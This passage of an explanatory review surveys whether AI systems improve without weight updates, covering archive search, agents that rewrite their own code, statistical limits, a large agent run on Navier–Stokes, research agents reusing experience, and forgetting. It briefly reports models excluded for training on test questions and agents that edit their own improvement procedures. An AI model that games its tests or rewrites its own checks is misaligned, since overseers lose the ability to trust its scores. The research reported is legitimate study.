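Writing, storage and retrieval are unlikely to fail when the whole history is in the context, yet the best result in that setting is a gain of 29.9%. Part of the remaining 70% is impossible for any learner to gain, such as the credit for radio channels that have yet to transmit. But models also fail to use information they have. The agent that dismissed 28 groups of patients had seen the variables it needed, and the models that played Alchemy did better after summarising what was already in their context.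 GPT-5.4 scored higher on the database questions with Mem0's extracts than with everything it had seen (17.2 against 13.9), though with five runs of each, the difference could be chance.

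## How far can a system improve by search while its model stays fixed?

A system can test everything its model proposes and keep what works, rather than rely on the model's judgement about which lessons to keep. An evaluator, a program or test that scores proposals without human help, makes the selection, so the model only has to produce something good occasionally. Through this kind of search, fixed models have reached results they would almost never reach in a single attempt. How far the search can go depends largely on whether the evaluator can recognise a partial solution.

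### The archive loop

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, searches for short programs that solve mathematical problems. One of these was the cap set problem. It asks for the largest set of points in a grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line (including lines that wrap around the edges). FunSearch repeats four steps:

1. The harness draws two programs from the archive, favouring those with high scores.
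2. It puts them in the context, the worse one first, and asks the model for a further improved version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and counts the points in the cap set it builds.
4. The harness discards programs that crash or break the rules and stores the others with their scores.

The archive consists of separate populations. Every few hours, the harness clears the worst half of them and restarts each from a good program in one of the remaining populations. This stops a single early success from taking over the search. FunSearch built a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. A run takes around a million samples.

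AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, uses stronger models, gives them more information about earlier attempts, and edits whole files instead of one short function. It typically needs thousands of samples rather than millions. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. It also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres, which freed 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

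Neither system changes the model's weights during the search, so all lasting learning goes into the archive, which is part of the harness state. Each prompt includes only a few stored programs, so the archive can grow without filling the context window.

### What partial credit is worth

Suppose a solution requires four changes to a program. Once the earlier changes are in place, the model makes the next one in one sample out of 1,000. The chance that a single sample contains all four is

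(1/1,000)⁴ = 1/10¹²

so a search that starts from scratch every time needs a trillion samples on average. Now suppose the evaluator can recognise each change. The harness stores the first program that contains the first change and puts it in the context for later samples, and it does the same for the second and third changes. Each change takes 1,000 samples on average, so the whole solution takes about 4,000. With some bad luck it takes longer, but the search has a 95% chance of finishing within about 7,750 samples.

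The saving shrinks quickly if some of the changes earn no credit:

| Changes the evaluator can recognise | Average number of samples |
|---|---|
| All four | 4,000 |
| All except the second | 1 million |
| All except the first and third | 2 million |
| All except the second and third | 1 billion |
| Only the finished solution | 1 trillion |

If the second change earns no credit, the harness can't distinguish a program that contains it from the other 999 attempts. It can either keep sampling until the model makes the second and third changes together, or keep all thousand attempts and try to extend each one a thousand times. Both take about a million samples. Two uncredited changes in a row require far more samples than two separate ones, because the model has to get three changes right without any feedback in between.

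Mistakes by the evaluator also increase the number of samples needed. Suppose it accepts every correct change but also one in a hundred wrong ones. A thousand samples will then produce one correct first change and about ten false ones, and the harness has to extend all eleven programs. By the fourth change it has to extend about 1,100 programs, which raises the total from 4,000 samples to 1.2 million.

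The example assumes that the fourth change is no harder for the model than the first. With frozen weights it may well be harder, because each change takes the program further from anything in the training data. If the odds of finding the next change fall tenfold at each step, the search takes 1.1 million samples, about 90% of them for the last change. Byrnes's argument about new concepts implies that the odds fall steeply.

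Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, give two reasons an evaluator might fail to credit a step. First, the result may arrive late, as with a drug that needs years of clinical trials. If each of the 4,000 samples were a month-long experiment, running them in sequence would take 333 years, although a thousand laboratories working in parallel would need only about six months. Second, there may not yet be a test that could detect the step's value. Concepts such as entropy and the gene proved useful through theories and experiments that were possible only once people had those concepts. Cao and Yang suggest keeping a varied population of apparently useless ideas until a use for them emerges.

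### Agents that rewrite their own code

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve the programs they produce. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from 2025, applies the same loop to an agent's own code, so its archive contains versions of the agent. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. DGM tests its rewrites on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

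According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), DGM chooses an agent to modify with a probability proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the agent's score, c is the number of modified versions it already has, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An agent that scores 50% and has nine such "children" gets a weight of 0.050. An agent that scores 20% and has none gets 0.047, so DGM is almost as likely to choose it. This helps when a useful change lowers the score until a later one complements it.

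On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, DGM then picks a task that the chosen agent failed. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of the attempt, including the results of hidden tests, and proposes an improvement meant to apply beyond that task. The agent edits its own code to implement the improvement. DGM tests the new version on ten tasks and, if it does well enough, on fifty more. Ten tasks give only a rough indication, because an agent that solves 14% of tasks has a 22% chance of solving none of the ten.

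Over 80 rounds, DGM raised its score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that DGM with Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software.

DGM improves its update rule, U, only indirectly. A better coding agent is also better at editing its own code, but the procedure that reads logs and proposes improvements stays fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this indirect improvement works only if doing the task and improving the agent require the same skills. An agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at editing its own code. They therefore put the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program that the agent can edit in full. The model is still frozen, and people still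 determine how the system chooses and tests agents.

On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly as much as DGM. Zhang and colleagues also had them predict whether conferences accepted research papers, and design reward functions that teach a simulated four-legged robot to move. These are the median scores from five runs on tasks that the search had not used:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
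|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| With a fixed improvement procedure | 0 | 0.213 |
| Without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution built by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The initial agent scored 0 on paper decisions because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Tossing a coin in the right format would have scored 0.5, so the rise to 0.710 is less impressive than it looks. The existing solution's score of 0.630 is a better baseline for judging what the search achieved. The lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task.

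There is better evidence that the hyperagents improved their ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues took agents from these runs, froze their improvement procedures and had them build graders for olympiad mathematics. Within 50 attempts they produced much better graders, whereas the initial agent typically made no progress. Nearly all the gain came from the improvement procedure, which had acquired features such as a persistent memory and a record of past scores. Some of the gain may come from knowledge about output formats, since the initial grader scored zero because its output was in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

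### Making more use of the archive

Newer systems take more information from the archive. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) addresses this by judging each agent by the results of all its descendants as well as its own, so a mediocre agent whose descendants do well gets more chances.

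*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also changes the evidence used for each edit. DGM bases each edit on one failed attempt. The new system can compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, or a failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task.

Comparing failures across tasks can help an editor find a fault. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the agent's code, one of which is faulty. After a single failure, an editor choosing at random has a one in ten chance of fixing the right part. If the same fault causes a failure on another task, and the two tasks share only three parts, the editor can choose among those three, and the chance rises to one in three. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that the comparison is sound, which may not hold for real logs.

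Liu and colleagues tested their system with the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a budget of 200 test runs and 24 edits. Its score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on a Polyglot subset, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%, and from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%. The SWE-bench difference between the two systems is only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues note that cost limited how often they could repeat the experiments.

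The improved code also helped other models. When Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the code that Qwen evolved on SWE-bench, its score rose from 45% to 75%. With the code evolved on Polyglot, it solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark, which leaves little room for later systems to show improvement.

Much of this progress probably comes from removing obstacles in the harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than the much smaller Qwen model with the initial code, so that code probably limited its performance. Once those obstacles are gone, further gains have to come from better ways of working or from a better model. The choice of model matters a great deal. Qwen scored 68.3% before any evolution, well above the 50% that DGM reached with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after its whole search, although the initial agents and the SWE-bench subsets may have differed.

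### Can a fixed representation express a new idea?

There are several arguments that such a search must eventually hit a ceiling, and each depends on assumptions that real systems may not meet.

In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) argue that "a fixed representation cannot express a variable it omits". If a model of a disease has no variable for the gene responsible, trying more values for the existing variables will never reveal the gene. Similarly, an evaluator that measures only a training script's final score can't direct the search towards scripts that use less memory.

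This is true if the system can't add a variable. But a system that writes programs can define new variables and functions, and Python can express any computation. Cao and Yang therefore define the limit relative to a search budget. They consider a new concept worth adding if it shortens solutions across a family of tasks by more than the length of its definition, and brings some tasks within the budget that were previously beyond it. A function that combines the four changes from the earlier example could do this, because later programs would need only one line to call it.

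Cao and Yang acknowledge that DreamCoder, a program-writing system that turns recurring pieces of code into library functions, already does a limited version of this. They doubt that current systems can do it outside narrow domains with a supplied evaluator. So the argument about a frozen model with a harness is mainly about whether the system will identify a useful new concept after producing one.

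### Can a model leave its own support?

The support of a model is the set of outputs to which it assigns a probability above zero. Suppose a developer repeatedly samples from a model, keeps the best outputs and trains the model to produce them more often. If each round only changes the relative weights of existing outputs, then

Q_new(x) ∝ Q(x) · w(x)

where Q(x) is the old probability of output x and w(x) is the weight it gets. An output with Q(x) = 0 stays at zero however many rounds there are.

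For a language model this proves almost nothing, because its last step makes every probability positive. As Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, set out, the model computes a number z for every token v in its vocabulary and converts these into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability because exp(z) is never zero, so almost any string has some chance of appearing, including any correct proof short enough to write down. The exceptions come from practical measures, such as sampling rules that drop the least likely tokens.

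The useful measure of what search can find is practical reach, the set of outputs a system is likely to produce within its sampling budget. With N samples, a system will probably never see an output whose probability is far below 1/N. Training can extend practical reach without changing the model's support, which is the set of outputs with nonzero probability. Suppose an improvement requires four independent changes, each with a probability of one in 1,000, so that the probability of making all four at once is one in a trillion. If training on successful steps raises the probability of each change to one in ten, the probability of making all four rises to one in 10,000.

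Search can extend what a model can produce in practice without any training, because the model's probabilities depend on its context c as well as its weights. The finished solution has a probability of 10⁻¹² when c contains nothing from the archive, and 10⁻³ when c contains a program with three of the changes. The limit for a frozen model therefore depends on which chains of steps the evaluator can recognise and how likely the model is to make each step.

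### Does self-training degrade a model?

Zenil and colleagues examine what happens when each model learns only from the previous model's output. With unlimited samples and perfect training, the new model is an exact copy of the old one, so it is neither better nor worse. With N samples per generation, the copy loses rare outputs by chance. In their simplified version, where the sampled frequencies become the next generation's probabilities, each generation loses on average 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 1,000 samples per generation, half of the original diversity is gone after about 700 generations.

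The calculation assumes that each generation completely replaces the previous one, with no older data kept, and that nothing outside the model selects among its outputs. Zenil and colleagues stress that an independent evaluator changes this. A chess program can generate all its own training games because the rules determine who won, and a proof checker can reject a bad proof regardless of the model's confidence in it. The calculation doesn't apply to FunSearch and DGM, which have independent evaluators and don't train the model.

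Even a shrinking supply of outside information can be enough to remove a system's initial error, if it doesn't shrink too fast. In another simplified model, each generation mixes some outside data with the previous generation's output. The initial error disappears in the long run if the outside share falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of it remains forever if the share falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

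The argument matters more when a system also controls its own evaluator. If the same model proposes changes and judges them, a rising score may only mean that the proposals increasingly match the model's own criteria.

### The statistical limit

An agent that keeps modifying itself to raise its score can fit the peculiarities of its test. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) makes this precise using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. In one example, a learner classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit. At degree ten, it can match any labelling of eleven points, including a random one, so a perfect score on eleven points is no evidence that it has learned anything.

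Their main theorem concerns the guarantee that a learner with enough examples will get close to the best rule available to it, whatever the source of the data. A self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has finite VC dimension. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a modification only if it passes two tests. The new rules must stay within a family of VC dimension K, chosen in advance, and the error on n separate validation examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and ε allows for chance:

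ε ≍ √((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails and ≍ means "equal up to a constant factor". With that constant set to one, K = 10 and δ = 5%, an agent with 60 validation tasks would have to cut its error rate by more than 93 percentage points before it could accept any change. To accept improvements of around five points, it would need about 20,800 tasks.

None of the self-modifying agents come close to meeting this standard, although they don't formally violate the theorem's condition. A frozen model whose harness stores B bits can form at most 2ᴮ different systems, so its VC dimension is at most B. But one megabyte of code and notes is about eight million bits, so the guarantee would require millions of test tasks.

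The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so an agent without such a guarantee may still do well on new tasks. Liu and colleagues tested the agents that had evolved on Polyglot on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent fell from 16.7% to 13.3%, while the agent from their own system rose to 26.7%. Overfitting is a real danger, but it doesn't prevent all progress. One precaution, which *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* attributes to the AIDE² system, is to keep a self-modification only after a hidden evaluation.

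### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that, according to Quanta Magazine, were still open. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a smooth outside force can make a fluid initially at rest develop unbounded speeds within a finite time. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up.

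OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI gave some groups of agents versions of the problem that called for a proof that fluids always stay smooth, and gave other groups versions that called for a disproof. The solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and verify it.

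OpenAI describes three ways in which findings spread:

- Agents sent messages to others in their own group. The work on Navier–Stokes involved 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, or one message for every 48,000 tokens.
- OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to gather the most useful insights from each group and put them in new prompts for the groups. The group that found the solution had received such prompts.
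- Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and included the Euler solution in their prompts.

In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't explain how agents decided what to send and to whom, whether they shared files or notes, or how they checked intermediate results. It also doesn't explain how Codex judged which insights were useful, or how often OpenAI repeated that step. These details would help outsiders judge how much the sharing contributed compared with the stronger model or the number of agents.

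The run resembles the four-step search more than a trillion independent attempts. Even if each attempt were a single token long, a trillion of them would need nearly eight times the output that the agents produced. The Euler solution served as an intermediate step. OpenAI's researchers recognised its value and redirected the search, so the agents didn't manage the whole process on their own. Computing power was also important. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

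The model was also not strictly frozen, because it was still in training and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version during the run. The announcement doesn't indicate how much this helped. The source of the ideas is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, the search may have started closer to the solution.

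Despite these complications, the result is strong evidence against a low ceiling on improvement by search with a fixed model. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for about 90 years, so nobody could have expected a model to reproduce the answer from its training data. For most of the run, the agents had to build on one another's findings through text.

However, the ceiling arguments are weakest in mathematics. The language of mathematics could already express the solution, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had stated exactly what would count as one. A proof is either valid or not, so the statistical limit doesn't apply to the final result. It is still hard to judge whether a correct intermediate result will be useful, and OpenAI relied on Codex and its own researchers for that.

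A proof also requires no new observations, because a theorem follows from its axioms and enough computation can find a proof if one exists. Zenil and colleagues note that processing data can't create information about the world that the data doesn't contain, but that more computation can uncover consequences implicit in it.

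## Do AI research agents get better from one project to the next?

The Navier–Stokes agents worked on one set of problems for a few days. A research agent in regular use would go from one project to the next and could reuse its code, its methods and its knowledge of what went wrong. Several studies from 2026 tested whether machine-learning agents do this. Experience mostly helped them start faster. It did little to make them abandon a failing approach, and the evidence that it improves their final results is weaker than the evidence that it helps them start faster.

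### A series of half-hour projects

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* offers the most direct comparison of agents with and without experience from earlier tasks. The researchers gave five agents nine families of machine-learning tasks, with three to five tasks per family and 30 minutes for each task. Each agent did stateful runs, which continued one session with its files and results from task to task, and stateless runs, which kept nothing. The comparison covers 32 tasks per agent and leaves out the first task in each family, where neither run has experience to use.

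Tasks in a family share some structure but not a solution. In one family, the agent classifies examples that fall into two regimes, and one of 150 features reveals which regime applies. That feature stays the same across tasks, but the rules within each regime change. Other families involve forecasting electricity use and traffic, finding an equation that fits noisy data, and making predictions from ordinary tables. The agents saw neutral names for the datasets, so they couldn't recognise a famous one and apply a known solution.

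The study uses three measures, all calculated from hidden test data on a common scale of 0 to 100:

- The first-solution score is the score of the first valid submission.
- Search speed is the average, over the whole 30 minutes, of the best score so far. It counts as zero until the agent submits something valid.
- The final result is the score of the solution that the agent selects at the end.

Suppose two runs each submit one solution worth 80 points, the first after 6 minutes and the second after 15. Both runs have first and final scores of 80, but the faster run gets 64 points for search speed and the slower run gets 40.

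These are the gains, in points, from keeping the session:

| Agent | First solution | Search speed | Final result | Minutes to first valid solution (stateful / stateless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 | 9.5 / 18.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 7.7 / 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 | 6.1 / 8.5 |
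| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 8.4 / 9.2 |

Search speed improved for all five agents, though the smaller gains could be luck. When the researchers ran the GPT-5.6 Sol comparison three times, its gain in search speed varied by up to 7.1 points, which is more than the gain itself. They ran the other agents only once. The gains of about 21 points for Kimi and Sonnet are much less likely to be due to chance.

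### Where the lead comes from

The stateful runs had a large early lead that had almost disappeared by the deadline. Averaged over the five agents, their best solution so far was 24.0 points better after a quarter of the time, 15.7 after half, 6.5 after three quarters and 1.2 at the end.

Much of the early lead comes from one run having a valid solution before the other. Kimi saved 9.2 of its 30 minutes, and its stateless runs typically ended with a score of about 73. Having a solution of that quality for an extra 9.2 minutes adds about 22 points, which is roughly Kimi's whole gain in search speed. The same calculation gives about 20 points for Sonnet.

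The study's controls support this. When the researchers compared equal numbers of valid solutions from each run, Sonnet still gained 6.5 points, but the other agents' gains fell to between −0.5 and +1.7. Measuring time from each run's first valid solution gave similar results. When they also subtracted the score of that first solution, every agent's gain became slightly negative. Experience therefore helped the agents find their first valid solution sooner, or find a better one, but there is no sign that it helped them improve that solution afterwards.

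Sonnet was the only agent with a clearly better final result, and two of the nine families account for most of the difference. It gained 41.2 points on finding equations and 18.5 on energy forecasting, but an average of only about 1.2 on the other seven. Sonnet also had more room to improve, since it scored about 70 without memory, compared with about 80 for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rate of failed submissions fell from 31% without memory to 8% with it.

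### Relevant cards, irrelevant cards and no cards

A continuing session contains old code and conversation as well as knowledge. To test the effect of knowledge alone, the researchers started a new session for every energy-forecasting task and passed information from earlier sessions only through "insight cards". On each card, an agent had recorded a claim from earlier experiments, the evidence for it, and when it should and shouldn't apply. Some sessions got cards from earlier tasks in the same family, some got cards from unrelated tasks, and some got none.

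Three of the four agents tested produced better first solutions with relevant cards than with irrelevant ones, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but their search was slower. The fourth, Sonnet, had a worse first solution and a faster search. Final results differed by −3.2 to +1.0 points.

Sonnet's final result improved by 14.7 points with relevant cards and by 14.9 with irrelevant ones, compared with having no cards, so the relevance of the information doesn't explain the improvement. Reading any cards may have prompted more careful work, or the runs without cards may have gone worse by chance, since each condition covered only four tasks. This makes it harder to credit Sonnet's 18.5-point gain on the same family in the main experiment to lessons from earlier tasks.

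In one forecasting task about solar power, relevant cards helped. Their advice was to model a repeating pattern and then correct for what it missed. The agent checked whether the old cycle of 96 readings still applied, found a stronger cycle of 288 and adapted the method. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, against 1.41 for a session with irrelevant cards. By the end, the gap had narrowed to 0.41 against 0.48.

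Opus 5 shows how a sensible lesson can do harm. In the first task of one series, it began by testing five models, waited for the results and missed the deadline without submitting anything. It then made a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes, before any tuning. On a later task, it quickly trained a model on part of the data and made only two valid submissions. The stateless agent made eight valid submissions and combined eleven neural networks. On a measure of ranking accuracy where 1 is perfect, the stateful run scored 0.978 and the stateless run 0.998. Other jobs running on the same computer may have slowed the work, but the rule visibly changed what Opus tried.

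### Other tests of experience

Memory may help more when agents have longer to work or a better way of organising what they keep. In a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, Jaiswal (2026) gave GPT-5.4 agents three levels of notebooks: one for each task, one for each family of tasks and one for everything. New sessions read these notebooks. The agents worked on six machine-learning tasks in parallel, with 40 experiments per task.

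With notebooks, final results were better on five of the six tasks, and the average improvement across all six was 1.0%. The largest improvement was on recognising diseases in cassava leaves, where accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.9%. The cassava agent had also discovered that slow data loading was holding back training. Through the notebooks, this finding reached an agent learning to tell dogs from cats, which then checked its own data loading, doubled the number of loading processes and made about 145 passes over the data instead of 86. Its error measure fell by 9%.

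The notebooks also recorded why experiments failed. One attempt to average predictions over mirrored images crashed because of a programming error, and the agent marked the run as invalid instead of concluding that the idea didn't work. Once the error was fixed, the averaging improved the result.

Jaiswal calls these results preliminary. The version with notebooks also got extra model calls to reflect on the experiments, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the 1% average gain came from lessons learned on other tasks. All of it could have come from notes about the same task.

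*Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) reports a much larger improvement on 22 data-science competitions. The agent reached a medal-winning score in 9 of them on its first pass. It then retried the 13 failures with skills from earlier competitions and reached a medal-winning score in 8, for a total of 17. Some of those retries might have succeeded without new skills, and some of the general skills may have come from the first attempt at the same competition.

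A controlled test on eight competitions better shows how much organising skills helps. The agent won eight medals when it loaded only those of its 159 skills that matched the scope of the task, and five when it loaded all of them or none. The advantage is only three competitions, but it fits the earlier evidence that irrelevant history can cancel out the benefit of memory.

The effect also differs between models. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had seven models write down lessons from one research task and use them on others, across 19 tasks with time limits of two to twelve hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores rose by 0.093 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.063 for GPT-5.5, barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7 and fell by 0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's lessons stressed checking constraints and undoing bad changes, and its runs with a score of zero fell from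 13 out of 57 to none. Raising those 13 scores to about 0.41 would be enough to explain DeepSeek's gain. As with Sonnet's failed submissions, much of the benefit may have come from avoiding failure.

All three models that Li and colleagues tested both ways did better with written lessons than with access to the old workspace. On Continual Learning Bench, full records had usually beaten extracted lessons, but those records were already in the model's context, while Li and colleagues' agents had to decide which old files to open.

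### Carrying out a plan and rethinking it

An agent can learn to carry out its usual plan better without learning when to choose another. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined this in agents that post-train other models, which means giving a model further training so that it follows instructions or solves problems. They split the distance between an agent's score V and the best achievable score V* into two parts:

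V* − V = (V* − V*(s₁)) + (V*(s₁) − V)

Here s₁ is the agent's first plan and V*(s₁) is the best score this plan allows. Tuning settings and fixing bugs can reduce only the second part. Reducing the first part requires a different training method, data source or sequence of training stages.

In 1,338 attempts of up to ten hours each, the agents changed plan in only 74 of 3,557 transitions between one training run and the next, or 2.1%. They rarely changed even bad plans. On a set of competition mathematics problems where final scores stayed near zero, the agent that switched most did so only 10.6% of the time. The first plan also depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by training all of a model's weights on worked examples, while Codex usually trained only a small set of weights.

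Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of skills drawn from existing training software, and a second agent that evaluated its results. On three benchmarks, Opus without these aids had closed 48.6% of the gap between an untuned model and its developer's own tuned version. It closed 75.1% with all three aids and 65.5% without the journal, so the journal added about ten percentage points.

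Opus followed all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions for improving the current plan and none of the 21 for changing it. The journal recorded that training on examples had stopped helping on a programming benchmark, and the evaluator repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Opus wrote the script for this but never ran it, even though the lesson was in its notes and its context.

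A direct instruction worked better. The researchers copied a run partway through, told the copy to switch to a specific plan and compared it with the original, which had the same time left. The copies scored higher on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.4 points. When the researchers only asked Opus to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it decided to continue with its current plan every time. The researchers chose the alternatives themselves and tested only one copied run per benchmark, so the results show that a better plan was available but don't establish that switching usually helps. Newer models may also behave differently. The team tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 but excluded them because the models' results varied too much or the models trained on test questions.

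### From half an hour to several months

Three to five short tasks are enough to test whether an agent can reuse recent work, but not whether the benefit keeps growing. The nine minutes that Kimi saved are about 30% of a half-hour task. If experience saves only start-up time, the same nine minutes would be 0.15% of a 100-hour project. If the saving grows with the project, it could be weeks. A small test with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that experience saves only start-up time. As the time limit rose from 15 minutes to an hour, experience improved the agent's search speed and final results less, although it improved the first solutions more. In another test, GPT-5.4 did the same forecasting task after two, four or six others. Its first solution was better than without experience each time, but its final result never was. That test had only one run per condition.

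The short tasks also make it easy for a stateless agent to catch up, because it can solve each one from scratch in half an hour. Months of research may involve a chain of discoveries too long for any single session, like the five three-hour discoveries that an agent without a record could never complete in eight hours. An agent that starts afresh each session would not catch up by the deadline in such a project, so the small final gains in *Continual AutoResearch* don't imply that memory would matter little there. The gains also don't show that current agents could use memory well enough, since a series this short hardly tests what happens when notes pile up, summaries lose detail or old lessons go out of date.

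Evidence from a longer project is mixed. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week effort at Amazon to improve book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments and notes that carried over between jobs. In one of the project's two systems, the notes included an instruction not to retest 100 passes over the training data, which had already failed. The agent tested it at least six more times across several runs, often reasoning that circumstances had changed.

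The other system made substantial progress. A model tuned by engineers included the customer's next purchase among six recommended books 3.8% of the time, and the system raised this to an average of 6.2% over eleven test dates. One agent working alone had stalled at 4.2%. Progress resumed after the team added a second agent to fix code before each run and a third to suggest a new direction whenever results stopped improving. Chandran and colleagues did not repeat the work with the notes erased between jobs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from remembering earlier experiments.

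## Why is it hard to update a model's weights while it is in use?

Amazon's research agent kept retesting a setting despite having notes to leave it alone. Further training on the record might have changed its behaviour directly, without relying on the agent to follow a note. But a model stores many things in the same weights. The weights that would store Monday's crash also help to store grammar, arithmetic and Python, so teaching the model one thing can damage the rest.

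### How learning one task damages another

A model's loss on a task, L, measures how far its answers are from the right ones. The gradient, ∇L, lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. To learn a new task B, training takes many small steps of the form

θ → θ − η ∇L_B

where η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After one small step, the loss on an old task A has changed by about

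ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, the step on B also improves A. If it is negative, the gradients point in opposing directions and the step makes A worse.

For example, a model with only two weights could compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from the inputs x₁ and x₂. In task A, the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is 1. In task B, the inputs are (1, 1) and the right answer is 3. The loss is half the squared error. The model has already learned A, with weights (1, 0), and now trains only on B.

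Partway through, the weights are (1.5, 0.5). The model's answer to A is too high by 0.5, so ∇L_A = (0.5, 0). Its answer to B is too low by 1, so ∇L_B = (−1, −1). The dot product is −0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the formula gives a predicted increase of 0.05 in A's loss at the next step. That step changes the weights to (1.6, 0.6), and the actual increase is 0.055.

| Weights | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 3) | Loss on A | Loss on B |
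|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), at the start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| (1.6, 0.6), one step later | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| (2, 1), at the end | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 2), never reached | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate would reach the same end point in more steps. In the last row, the model gets both tasks right, so it had enough capacity for both. It lost A because the training on B included nothing to preserve A.

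A's loss started at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no damage from the first step. That step actually raises the loss by 0.02 because of curvature, which the formula leaves out, and from then on the gradients oppose each other. A single update can therefore look harmless even when a long series of them would do severe damage.

Training can reach (1, 2) by including examples of A, which pull w₁ back towards 1. It can also reach it by changing only w₂, which A doesn't use. Hou and colleagues describe methods that generalise this second approach, such as Orthogonal Gradient Descent, which removes the part of each step that would interfere with earlier tasks. This is harder in a language model because related tasks rely on many of the same weights.

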